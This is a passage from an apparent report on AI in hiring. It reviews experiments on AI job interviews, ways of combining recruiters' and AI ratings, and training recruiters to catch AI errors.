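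### When recruiters see a report on the interview

Aka and colleagues studied technical jobs on the recruitment platform micro1, where the AI interview lasts 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task. The AI also sends the recruiter a report that rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior" and gives an overall score out of 100. The report links to the recording and transcript, but recruiters rarely open them.

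In the first of the two experiments, described in the section on testing, hiring managers passed 46% of the finalists (the candidates shortlisted for the last interview) chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. The managers did not know which finalists had been chosen with the report. The report clearly changed whom recruiters picked. Finalists chosen with it had resume scores 5.6 points lower out of 100 than the other finalists, but the AI had rated about 48% of them at least mid-level in every skill it tested, compared with 23% of the others.

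The number of recruiters is a problem, as is the small number of finalists. Each recruiter worked only with the report or only without it, and the most candidates any of them reviewed was 266. That is also the size of the no-report group for the frontend engineering job, so one person may have judged that entire group. If the better recruiters happened to have the report, some of the 17.5-point difference is due to their skill rather than the report. The published standard error doesn't account for this.

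The second experiment tested the AI interview as a firm would use it. The platform advertised one job, for a junior frontend engineer, who builds the visible part of websites, and 34,493 people applied. Of these, 25,536 were randomly assigned to a hiring process with an AI interview and 8,957 to one without. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Hiring managers, who didn't know which group each finalist came from, passed 54% of those from the AI interview group and 34% of the others.

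That is 19 people against 12, a difference of seven. The 20-point gap has a standard error of 11.8, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to over 40. When Aka and colleagues reshuffled the group labels thousands of times (a permutation test), chance alone produced a gap this big about 15% of the time (p = 0.149). After they adjusted for the candidates' characteristics, the gap grew to 26 points and the p-value fell to 0.031. The result agrees with the first experiment but would be weak evidence on its own.

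The recruiters with AI interviews also had nearly three times as many applicants to choose from, which should help even if the interviews were worthless. In simulations, Aka and colleagues found that the larger pool could account for at most about 4.5 of the 20 points. A bigger reason for caution is that the recruiters without interviews had so little information. About one applicant in eight had the highest possible resume score, which means over a thousand in their group. Almost any extra information might have helped them choose among those applicants.

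Two of the four researchers, Ansari and Yazdani, are affiliated with micro1, which sells the tool and keeps its prompts and scoring method secret. The blind final interviews offer some protection against bias, but the findings would be more convincing if researchers without such ties replicated them on another platform.

### Checking what candidates claim

The frontend job required skill in three programming tools, React, JavaScript and CSS. Among applicants who completed the AI interview in the second experiment, 21% listed at least one of these skills on their resume but got the lowest rating for it, meaning they answered none of the questions about it correctly. For 7.5%, this was true of all three. In an audit of 720 earlier candidates for various jobs, 21.6% failed on at least one skill they claimed.

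To check the AI's ratings, Aka and colleagues hired an independent developer to read 60 of the transcripts and judge whether each candidate had shown any ability in each skill. The developer agreed with the AI in 96% of the 180 judgements. In the other seven, the AI's rating was higher.

This shows that the AI read the transcripts well, but not that 21% of candidates lied, because someone who knows React might freeze when a machine asks about it. The check also only tested whether the AI could tell "no ability" from "some ability". That is much easier than telling a mid-level developer from a senior one, and recruiters use the finer ratings too.

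### The three quarters who didn't finish

In both experiments, only about a quarter of the people invited to micro1's interview completed it. The first experiment avoids the problem of missing interviews by including only people who completed one. In the second, recruiters could shortlist people who hadn't completed the interview, but in practice recruiters ignored them.

It matters a great deal who dropped out, but this is hard to tell from the data. Age, experience, education, gender and resume score together explain less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Five months later, 16% of those who hadn't completed the interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who completed it and failed. Aka and colleagues think that people who finish are looking for work more seriously. That is plausible, but the firm may still have lost good candidates. An excellent engineer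 with a decent job might well skip a 40-minute interview with a machine and still be in the same job five months later. In the study by Avery and colleagues, many of the strongest applicants dropped out when they had to record an interview.

Applicants in the second experiment spent about 4,170 hours on the AI interviews that produced the better shortlist. The researchers estimate that recruiters saved about 78 hours, worth some $4,300, or about one hour for every 53 that applicants spent.

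PSG asked much less of its applicants, who only had a phone call of 10 to 20 minutes. Its results include everyone assigned to the AI, even those who gave up, so they are a better guide to what a firm gains after accounting for dropout, at least for jobs like these.

### New information and a second opinion

These results are better than most of those for AI recommendations. This may be because an AI interview gives the recruiter new information, while a tool that scores resumes gives her a second opinion on something she has already read.

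Suppose 100 people apply for an accounting job and all list payroll experience, but 20 of them have never run a payroll. If the recruiter and a screening tool both accept the claim, they will be wrong about the same 20, and combining their judgements won't help, however skilfully it is done. An interviewer who asks each applicant how to correct an overpaid salary will expose most of the 20, and the recruiter can then reject them without deciding whether she trusts an algorithm.

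A second opinion can still be useful when the AI reads the resume better than the recruiter does. But she benefits only if she defers to the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, which the earlier sections showed people do badly. She may have no way to tell which it is, since a score of 62 gives her nothing to check. An applicant's answer about overpaid salaries does give her something to check, and an experienced recruiter is likely to have the knowledge to do it.

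The first micro1 experiment comes closest to testing this idea. All its recruiters saw an automated resume score, so they all had a second opinion, and those who also had the interview report chose better finalists. Past data from the platform also support it. Aka and colleagues trained two models to predict who would pass the final interview. One used resume scores and similar facts, and the other also used the AI's skill ratings. Adding the ratings raised the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random candidate who passed above a random one who failed, from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs and from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ratings helped most where candidates had short careers and their resumes contained the least information. These figures cover only people whom recruiters had already put forward.

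The two studies support different claims, though. PSG compared an AI interviewer with a human one, so its gain comes from replacing the interviewer. The micro1 study compared an AI interview with no interview before the shortlist, so its gain comes from adding an interview. Human interviewers asking the same questions might have helped as much, but a firm would be unlikely to pay people to hold 6,400 interviews for one junior job.

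In practice, AI interviews can also give recruiters opinions as well as information. PSG's recruiters could judge the conversation itself, whereas micro1's mostly read the AI's ratings without looking at the conversation. Those ratings are recommendations based on new evidence, and a recruiter who doesn't open the transcript can't catch a wrong one, which puts her in the same position as the recruiters in an earlier section who relied on AI summaries. In the second micro1 experiment, the AI also labelled each completed interview as a pass or not, and 287 people passed. Recruiters concentrated on them, so the AI had in effect removed about 99% of the applicants before anyone made what the study counts as a human decision.

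An interview also adds new information only if the candidate answers the questions without help. Applicants already use language models to write their resumes, and they could use them to get answers during an interview. The micro1 report includes an automated score for signs of cheating, but neither study measured how much cheating goes undetected. As the models improve, this advantage of interviews over resumes could shrink.

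### The missing group

Recruiters made every decision in every group of PSG's experiment, although a headline such as Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* can suggest that the AI did the hiring. The experiment therefore shows that recruiters did better with AI interviews than with their own, and micro1's shows that they did better with an interview report than without one. Neither experiment shows whether they did better than the AI would have alone.

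Software might make the final decision better than recruiters do. After the AI interviews a candidate, the recruiter only has to combine an interview rating with two test scores, and formulas have outperformed experts at this kind of task for decades. When Avery and colleagues had an AI and recruiters score the same interviews, the AI's scores also predicted later careers better than the recruiters' did. PSG might have hired better still if software had also made the decisions, though its recruiters may have noticed things in the conversations that no score would capture.

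This comparison would have been fairly easy to add. micro1 could have sent a third group of 35 people to the final interview, chosen by AI score alone from the 287 who passed. If 23 of them had passed the final interview, the result would have favored the AI alone over the recruiters, whose group had 19 passes, while 15 would have favored the recruiters. But groups this small can reliably show only a gap of about a third, so a useful test would need several hundred finalists, and PSG makes enough offers to run one that large.

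Recent research comes close to comparing recruiters and AI working together with each working alone, but doesn't quite do so. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian and Reshidi find in their model of applicants' choices that a mix of human and AI screening gives the best overall results for firms and workers. This result comes from a simulation built on data in which people made all the decisions. *Improving AI Hiring*, a blog summary, describes a field experiment by Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2025) in which an algorithm did make hiring decisions. The algorithm did marginally better than managers, and among employees still at the firm when it awarded bonuses, those the algorithm had picked were more likely to get one. Because the algorithm and managers chose separately, the experiment provides little evidence of how well they could choose together.

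In *Can AI and AI-hybrids detect persuasion skills?* (2025), Chakraborty, Chiong, Dover and Sudhir test combining human and AI judgements for sales jobs. According to Aka and colleagues, the study used recordings of two-way video interviews to build both AI models and combined AI-human models that detect how persuasive a candidate is. Sales is a promising place to look for gains from the combination, because a person may sense persuasiveness that a transcript doesn't show. But merging human and AI judgements in a model is different from having a recruiter read a report and then decide, so success with one wouldn't guarantee success with the other.

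Jabarian lists on his website a field experiment on automated hiring decisions, planned with Reshidi, Henkel and Ruru Hoong, that was still being designed in early 2026. If the AI decides in one group and recruiters decide in another from the same AI interviews, the experiment could show whether the recruiters' decisions add anything.

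## How to arrange the recruiter's and the AI's judgements

When a recruiter and an AI judge the same candidates, a firm has to decide which of them judges first and what happens when they disagree. It can change either decision without buying a different tool. Few experiments have compared these arrangements in hiring, so much of the evidence comes from medicine, fact-checking and simulated selection tasks.

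### The recruiter rates first, then sees the score

The recruiter reads the candidate's file and records a rating. The software then shows her its score, and she keeps her rating or changes it. Because she rates the candidate first, the score can't influence her initial judgement, and the firm gets a record of what she would have decided alone.

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* tested when physicians should see an AI's advice. Some saw it after making an initial diagnosis, some saw it together with the patient's details, and some got no advice. Those who saw it after their initial diagnosis did best.

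*Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020), the closest test in hiring, found no significant difference in accuracy between people who saw an automated ranking before hearing the applicants, people who saw it after making a provisional choice, and people who never saw it. The researchers asked 122 people, mostly students, to hire sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, participants listened to one-minute recordings and chose one of six applicants. Those who saw the ranking after their provisional choice were more satisfied with their decisions and gained more confidence in their ability to select staff.

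By the fourth round almost everyone was choosing one of the best applicants, so the ranking could do little to improve their choices. The ranking was also always right, so the experiment couldn't show whether seeing it first makes people repeat its mistakes. Nor could it show a person and the tool together choosing better than either alone, because no one can improve on a perfect ranking.

Having recruiters rate candidates before they see the AI's judgement can fail because people stick to what they have already decided. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten sets of decisions from fields such as skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, though none from hiring. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. A recruiter who rates first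 is therefore fairly unlikely to adopt the AI's mistakes but prone to ignore its corrections, which makes rating first a poor choice if the AI is much the better judge.

This arrangement also saves the recruiter no reading time, because she has to open every file, so it suits a shortlist of fifteen candidates better than a pool of 141.

### The recruiter sees the score first

Most screening tools in the earlier sections, including the one at Jobindex that Kaya and Bogers studied, show the recruiter the AI's score or ranking before she reads the files.

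Showing a recruiter the AI's ranking first can save time, but only if she reads less. In Langer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the ranking first were no faster than the others, perhaps because they wanted to check an unfamiliar system. A recruiter who reads less will mostly skip the low-ranked files and miss any good candidates among them.

The score can also influence how she reads a file. If she knows the AI gave an accountant 40 out of 100, she may look for the reason and find one. Her rating then partly repeats the AI's, which makes it less useful as a second opinion.

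### A fixed formula combines the two ratings

In one arrangement, the recruiter and the AI rate every candidate separately, without access to each other's ratings. The firm puts both ratings on a common scale, adds them using weights it set beforehand, and ranks candidates by the total.

Putting the AI's scores and the recruiter's ratings on a common scale can change which candidate ranks first. Suppose the AI's scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the recruiter's ratings average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. Anna gets 75 from the AI and 3 from the recruiter, and Ben gets 65 and 4.6. Adding the raw numbers puts Anna well ahead, but only because the AI's scores are more spread out. Measured in standard deviations above the average, Anna gets 1.5 from the AI and 0 from the recruiter, and Ben gets 0.5 and 2. With 60% of the weight on the AI and 40% on the recruiter, Ben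 ranks first with a total of 1.1 to Anna's 0.9.

How much the recruiter's rating adds depends on three numbers: the predictive validity of her rating (r₁), that of the AI's score (r₂), and the correlation between the two (c). With the best possible weights, the combined validity is:

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × c) ÷ (1 − c²)]

With equal weights, it is:

E = (r₁ + r₂) ÷ √[2 × (1 + c)]

Suppose the recruiter's validity is 0.30, the AI's is 0.40, and their ratings correlate at 0.2. Combining the ratings with the best weights gives a validity of √[(0.09 + 0.16 − 0.048) ÷ 0.96] = 0.46, and equal weights give 0.70 ÷ √2.4 = 0.45. The best weights for the recruiter and the AI are in the ratio (r₁ − c × r₂) to (r₂ − c × r₁), where r₁ is the recruiter's validity, r₂ is the AI's, and c is the correlation between their ratings.

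| Correlation between the ratings | Validity with the best weights | Validity with equal weights | Recruiter's share of the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 39% |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0% |

If the recruiter's and the AI's ratings have a correlation of 0.2, combining them works better than using the AI alone. A firm that hires the top tenth of applicants will get hires who perform on average about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average applicant, compared with 0.7 using the AI alone. At a correlation of 0.6, equal weighting does slightly worse than the AI alone, because it gives half the weight to a weaker rating that mostly repeats the stronger one. At 0.75, the recruiter's rating adds nothing to the AI's, although it has a validity of 0.30.

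Seeing the AI's score first could reduce how much the recruiter's judgement adds. If it raises the correlation between her judgements and the AI's from 0.2 to 0.6 and leaves her validity at 0.30, most of the benefit of including her disappears.

The recruiter's rating also needs a fixed weight in the formula. Suppose she instead sees both ratings and combines them in her head. If her overall impressions correlate at 0.8 with the best formula, and her departures from it are unrelated to performance, the validity of her impressions is 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.37, which is lower than the AI's alone. To beat the AI, her impressions would have to correlate with the formula at 0.87 or more. People also tend to ignore the overlap between the two ratings. In an interview with MIT IDE, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's digital economy research group, the economist Alex Moehring says his research found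 this bias. If the recruiter and the AI both favour a candidate for the same degree, she may count it twice.

So a recruiter's rating helps when it is independent of the AI's, has a fixed weight and predicts the outcome. In Avery and colleagues' interview study, the recruiters' scores had a validity of about 0.08 for predicting whether candidates found a new job, the AI's had 0.14, and the two correlated at 0.43. By the formulas above, combining them with the best weights would leave the validity at 0.14, and equal weights would lower it to 0.13.

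A firm can measure the correlation between the recruiter's and the AI's ratings from its applications alone. It is harder to measure how well each rating predicts performance, because the firm has performance data only for the people it hires. Even with 100 hires, a correlation of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.18. Most firms should therefore pick sensible round weights for the two ratings and keep to them. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) explains how to build such rules.

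The formula fails when the recruiter knows a decisive fact about one candidate, because a fixed weight can't adjust for it. She should then correct the record and rerun the formula. For example, if three listed employers were one company that was sold twice, she can enter them as one. Letting her change the total instead would allow ordinary overrides again.

For yes/no decisions, Berger and colleagues propose a vote in which a person and the AI judge each case independently. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers reconstructed such votes from decisions that people had made without AI. In all ten datasets, the votes were more accurate than the decisions of people who saw the AI's advice. The difference was 4.45 percentage points when the datasets were pooled.

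On average, the vote doesn't add much to the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI was right in 21 of those. People who saw the AI's advice got about 17 or 18 of the 34 right. Based on the reported averages, the second person's tiebreaks were right in about 21, which is what a firm would get by following the AI every time. The vote therefore recovers the accuracy people lose by rejecting good advice.

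The vote also takes more work, since between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreak, depending on the dataset. A firm could give that job to its best recruiter. Among people who judged poorly on their own, the vote beat AI advice by 17 points when the tiebreaker was a strong judge, but did one point worse than AI advice with a weak one.

### The AI decides clear cases and passes on close ones

Suppose the AI estimates the probability p that a candidate is suitable. The firm lets it reject everyone below a lower limit and advance everyone above an upper limit, and the recruiter decides the rest. If the estimates are accurate, the AI's decision is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The recruiter should decide the cases in which she would be right more often than that.

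Agarwal and colleagues worked out the limits for their fact-checking task by measuring how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the estimate was 50%, meaning the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement helped. When it was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than the AI because they didn't follow it closely enough.

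| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides clear cases, people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% |

The bottom arrangement is complementary because it beats both people alone and the AI alone. In a later experiment, every prediction was within 1.6 points of the actual result. Almost all the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate on close cases added only 0.3 points, since the estimate carries little information when the AI is unsure.

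The gain may not last as AI improves. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement still sent some statements to people but was barely more accurate than the AI alone. People could add more only if they had information that the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists.

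In hiring, the weak point is the AI's estimate. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen resumes, found that the same score out of 100 meant different things in different models, so a firm that changes models can't keep its old limits. When the stronger of two resumes came first, two of the models chose it less than half the time. A case can therefore look clear only because of the order in which the AI read the files.

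A confident estimate may also rest on too little evidence. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), on automated interviews, points out that a candidate's partial account of her work may not be enough to support either a good or a bad rating. It proposes making the AI abstain unless the evidence meets explicit requirements, but does not establish that this leads to better decisions.

A firm can test its limits on automation before relying on them. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as a statistical problem of automating as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them, as measured by experts' evaluations, below a standard. Suppose experts review 200 cases that the AI classifies as clear and find six mistakes. The true error rate is then probably between 1% and 6%, and the firm can decide whether that is low enough.

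An employer that lets the AI decide clear cases alone should keep checking those decisions, because most will be rejections, where mistakes stay hidden. Sending the recruiter a random sample of the rejections, without the AI's verdict, would expose some of the mistakes. The legal limits on solely automated decisions apply to these cases even if a person decides all the others.

### The recruiter sets the criteria and the AI applies them

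The recruiter can also use her judgement before any applications arrive, by deciding which criteria count and how much, for example 50% for a work sample, 30% for experience and 20% for an interview rating. The software then applies those weights to every applicant.

*The Effects of Autonomy in Mechanical Prediction on Perceived Stakeholder Perceptions* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) compared this with three alternatives. The 269 participants, recruited online, had experience of hiring decisions. Each made 40 predictions of job performance from applicants' interview ratings and their scores on tests of mental ability and conscientiousness.

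| How people made predictions | Average predictive validity |
|---|---|
| Judged each applicant as a whole | 0.16 |
| Adjusted a formula's prediction as they saw fit | 0.28 |
| Chose their own weights, which a formula then applied | 0.31 |
| Used the prescribed formula unchanged | 0.36 |

People who adjusted the formula's predictions did better than people without it but worse than the formula alone, which is augmentation without complementarity. People who chose the weights instead lost less accuracy, keeping three quarters of the formula's advantage over unaided judgement. Even poorly chosen weights are at least the same for every applicant. However, everyone worked from the same three numbers, so the adjusters had no private knowledge to add. A recruiter who has such knowledge might lose less by adjusting.

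Recruiters may refuse to use a prescribed formula. Participants who kept some say expected others to credit them with much more control and competence than did participants who had to apply the prescribed formula. They were also somewhat more willing to use the procedure, though that difference could be close to zero. In *Naar een professionelere selectiepsychologie*, a Dutch overview of their research, Neumann, Niessen and Meijer likewise conclude that leaving decision-makers some autonomy encourages them to use algorithms.

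A recruiter will choose better weights if she knows which facts predict performance. *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures* reports two studies in which 342 people predicted university applicants' grades and chances of dropping out. Learning how well each fact predicted the outcome slightly improved the predictions of those who chose weights. It didn't help those who judged applicants as a whole or adjusted a model's predictions, perhaps because they had to apply the information again for each applicant.

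The software will apply a bad criterion as consistently as a good one. If the recruiter gives 30% of the weight to a prestigious degree, every applicant without one scores lower. Before using her weights, the firm should test them on past applications and see whom they screen out. A language model may also apply the criteria inconsistently. A formula applies weights exactly, but a model judging from a resume whether someone has "strong client experience" may judge the same evidence differently depending on what else is in its input. Having it score each criterion for one resume at a time at least removes the effect of the order in which resumes appear.

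### Making people think before they accept advice

A firm that lets recruiters see AI recommendations can use cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance to try to make people think harder. For instance, the firm can delay the advice or require recruiters to say why it might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, traces the idea to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. In the earlier work it describes, stricter versions improved decisions, but people found them less pleasant to use.

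The results on forcing are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that reviews this research, reports that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. But three forcing methods failed in an experiment with 373 participants who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, so the method may work least well for those who need it most. Forcing also targets over-reliance, whereas recruiters in several experiments lost more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice.

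Explanations can make over-reliance worse. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested the effect of explanations in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, using a simulated hiring task with 752 online participants. Participants predicted whether a firm would hire each of 40 candidates, based on ratings of education and experience. For the last 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, which strongly affected the right answer and which they knew the AI didn't have. They made a prediction, saw the AI's recommendation with no, brief or extensive reasoning, and then predicted again.

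| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same facts | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when the person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People used what they knew, but they used it less when they saw the AI's reasoning. The experiment already forced participants to make an initial decision and to wait five seconds before they could answer, but neither requirement prevented this. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same facts. The groups that saw it therefore started from a higher level and had less to gain. The participants also weren't recruiters, and the experiment compared ways of showing advice, so it didn't test whether people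 and the AI together do better than either alone.

*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants in all, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task. A recruiter can check "no payroll experience listed" in seconds, but to check "limited leadership potential" she would have to assess the candidate all over again. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), an experiment with 410 human resources managers in Germany, compared a plain recruiting dashboard with three kinds of explanation. How helpful and trustworthy managers found the explanations depended on how much they knew about AI.

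Showing the AI's confidence has worked better, at least outside hiring, and the display can be simple. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking task, predicted accuracy was 73.2% with a three-level signal, like a traffic light, 73.5% with exact percentages, and 67.3% without AI. *Why not both?* (2023) found that people gained from a model's help mainly when they were unsure and the model was confident, so the recruiter's confidence is worth recording too.

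*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) applies the idea to hiring with a screening display that shows recruiters how uncertain the AI's assessments of candidates are. Recruiters may hold this uncertainty against a candidate. But an assessment may be uncertain because the AI's training data included few careers like hers, which is no evidence of how good she is. A label such as "read this file yourself" would be safer than a low confidence score.

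### Weaker AI, or the better AI and a different procedure

Dell'Acqua found that recruiters put in less effort when they had a better AI tool. This suggests, oddly, that employers could keep recruiters reading applications by deliberately giving them a worse tool, or a vaguer version of the better tool's scores.

Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment is evidence against this, since people's lower effort didn't cancel the benefit of more precise estimates. Even mild blurring, into a three-level signal, gave slightly lower predicted accuracy than exact percentages. But the median participant spent only 44 minutes on the study, so it can't show how attentive a recruiter would be after six months with a good tool.

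Dell'Acqua's own results also support keeping the better tool. It would have been right 85% of the time alone, while the recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. Cancelling half of their overrides at random would have halved that gap and raised accuracy to nearly 80%, without anyone's judgement improving. A procedure that cancelled mostly bad overrides would raise accuracy further.

A weaker tool might keep recruiters in practice, but it makes the advice worse for every candidate. A firm can instead keep them in practice by hiding the AI's score on, say, a random tenth of files, so that the recruiter has to judge those candidates herself. This also gives the firm the independent ratings it needs to measure the correlation between her judgements and the AI's. Nobody seems to have tested this on recruiters.

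### Which arrangement suits which job

No experiment has compared all five arrangements with real recruiters, so these matches are a judgement from partial evidence.

| Arrangement | Volume | Cost of a wrong decision | What the recruiter knows that the AI doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter rates first, then sees the score | Low, such as a shortlist | High | Specific facts about some candidates |
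| Recruiter sees the score first | High, when she can't read every file | Low, with later stages to catch errors | Little |
| Fixed formula combines both ratings | Low to medium, since both rate everyone | High | Something about most candidates, such as a phone interview |
| AI decides clear cases | High | Low in the clear cases, with regular checks on rejections | Something useful in the close cases |
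| Recruiter sets the weights | High | Moderate, after a trial on past applications | What the job needs, more than facts about candidates |

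## How recruiters should be trained to use AI

Whichever arrangement a firm picks, it works better if recruiters can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. Training can get people to check recommendations more thoroughly, at least for an hour or two. It is much less certain that training helps them choose better candidates, and no trial seems to have measured the quality of hires made by recruiters trained to use AI. The most promising method is to let trainees work with a tool that actually fails, but the evidence for it comes from engineering students running a simulated spacecraft.

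### Warnings and reminders of responsibility

Telling people about automation bias probably helps less than one would hope. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a flight-simulator experiment in which people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to check did better than people who were only prompted to check.

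Kupfer and colleagues tested two kinds of instruction on a hiring task. Their 93 participants were mostly psychology students, and only ten had any experience in human resources. Each used an AI dashboard to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with at most ten minutes per job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by clicking past the overview to an applicant's detailed pages.

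Everyone read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that checking was essential. Another read that they were legally responsible for the decision and would have to explain it afterwards.

| | Basic description | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most detailed applicant pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
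| Right applicants picked out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants picked out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning led people to look at more pages (d = 0.67, where d is the difference in standard deviations), but it didn't significantly improve their choices. On the second job, the warned group also looked longer at applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But they didn't spend more time on the applicants' pages overall (about 337 seconds, compared with 344 in the group with the basic description), so the warning mainly changed where they looked.

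The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the warning. Participants already picked more than four of the five right applicants, and with about 30 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.6 applicants or more. People who opened more pages chose better (the correlation was 0.49 for the first job), but this may be because careful people both open more pages and judge better. If opening pages did cause the better choices, the extra pages people opened after the warning would have added about a quarter of a right applicant, too little to detect here.

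Reminding participants that they were responsible did not change their checking or their choices. Kupfer and colleagues note that people in experiments expect to be evaluated anyway, so the reminder may have added little. They also cite research in which people performed better when they had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer for its result. A firm that wants careful screening should probably ask recruiters to explain their decisions instead of telling them that they are accountable.

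All the participants had the dashboard, and nobody tested the dashboard alone. The experiment compares ways of instructing people who use AI, so it isn't evidence of augmentation or complementarity.

### Meeting real failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared people who were only warned that an automated aid could fail with people who also experienced its failures. They trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system, and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that it could fail. For half of them, it raised no alarm for two of ten faults during training, and the experimenter told these students afterwards how many they had detected.

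In the test that followed, the aid raised no alarm for the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| Mistake in the test | Only warned | Warned and met failures in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The first row shows a very large effect, though in groups this small the difference is only about eight people against two. The difference had disappeared by the second fault, because the students who had only read a warning had by then experienced a failure too. They apparently learned as much from one real failure during the test as the others did from two failures in training.

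A recruiter is unlikely to catch up in this way. In the simulation, an unnoticed fault soon pushed oxygen or pressure out of range. But if a tool ranks an excellent accountant 130th and the recruiter never opens her file, nothing alerts the recruiter to the error, so somebody needs to point it out.

The training also had a narrow effect. Students who had experienced missing alarms looked at more of the system's readings while the aid was silent, but they didn't check its diagnoses any better. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same group in which the failures in training were wrong diagnoses. Those trainees checked diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch the system more closely between alarms. Trainees seem to become suspicious only of the function that failed during their training. For recruiters, a missing alarm is like a good candidate ranked low, and a wrong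 diagnosis is like a recommendation to advance someone unsuitable, so a course should include both kinds of error.

More checking wouldn't have prevented every mistake. A fifth of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings that contradicted it.

Neither experiment shows how long the effects of training last, so a firm can't assume they persist for months. Bahner and colleagues trained the students and gave them a 100-minute test on the same day, and Kupfer and colleagues' participants began screening as soon as they had read the instructions.

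More recent research with human resources staff has measured AI literacy instead of teaching it. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, for example, managers may have overrated their own AI literacy. A firm should therefore test what recruiters can do with the tool, because it can't learn this by asking how well they understand it or whether they finished a course.

### A programme in five parts

The programme below combines these results with those of earlier sections. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

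| Part | What the recruiter does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Error rates | Learns how often the tool is wrong, and about whom | Inferred: the hiring experiment tested only a general warning |
| 2. Practice candidates | Rates people with known outcomes before and after seeing the AI's recommendation | Inferred, with indirect support from studies of feedback |
| 3. Planted errors | Works with a tool that sometimes fails, then learns what she missed | Tested on engineering students |
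| 4. Overrides | Learns when to go against the tool | Inferred |
| 5. Continuing feedback | Sees which errors she caught and which right recommendations she overturned | Inferred from comparisons between studies |

Specific error rates would be more useful to a recruiter than a general warning that the AI can make mistakes. For example, a trainer could tell her that, of every 100 accountants the tool rejected in the pilot, 20 were suitable, and that eight of those 20 had foreign certificates. She needs separate figures for rejections and recommendations, because a tool can be good at one and poor at the other. She also needs them for each type of job, and for groups such as career changers, women or older applicants. The trainer should explain that figures for small groups are rough. If the tool was wrong about six of 30 career changers, its true error rate for them could plausibly be anywhere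 from about 6% to 34%.

To practise, the recruiter rates, say, 60 past applicants, sees the AI's recommendation for each, rates them again and then learns who was suitable. At five minutes per applicant, this takes a working day at most. It measures the accuracy of the recruiter alone, the AI alone and the two together, which are the figures needed to tell whether the two choose better together. With 60 applicants, each figure has a margin of error of around ten to twelve percentage points, which is small enough to identify a recruiter who is much less accurate than the AI.

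The practice set must include people the firm rejected. If it contains only people the firm hired, the recruiter will never see a good candidate whom both the tool and earlier recruiters turned away. The simplest source is an old vacancy for which every applicant took a marked work-sample test. All the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment practised with feedback, so it doesn't show whether the practice helped.

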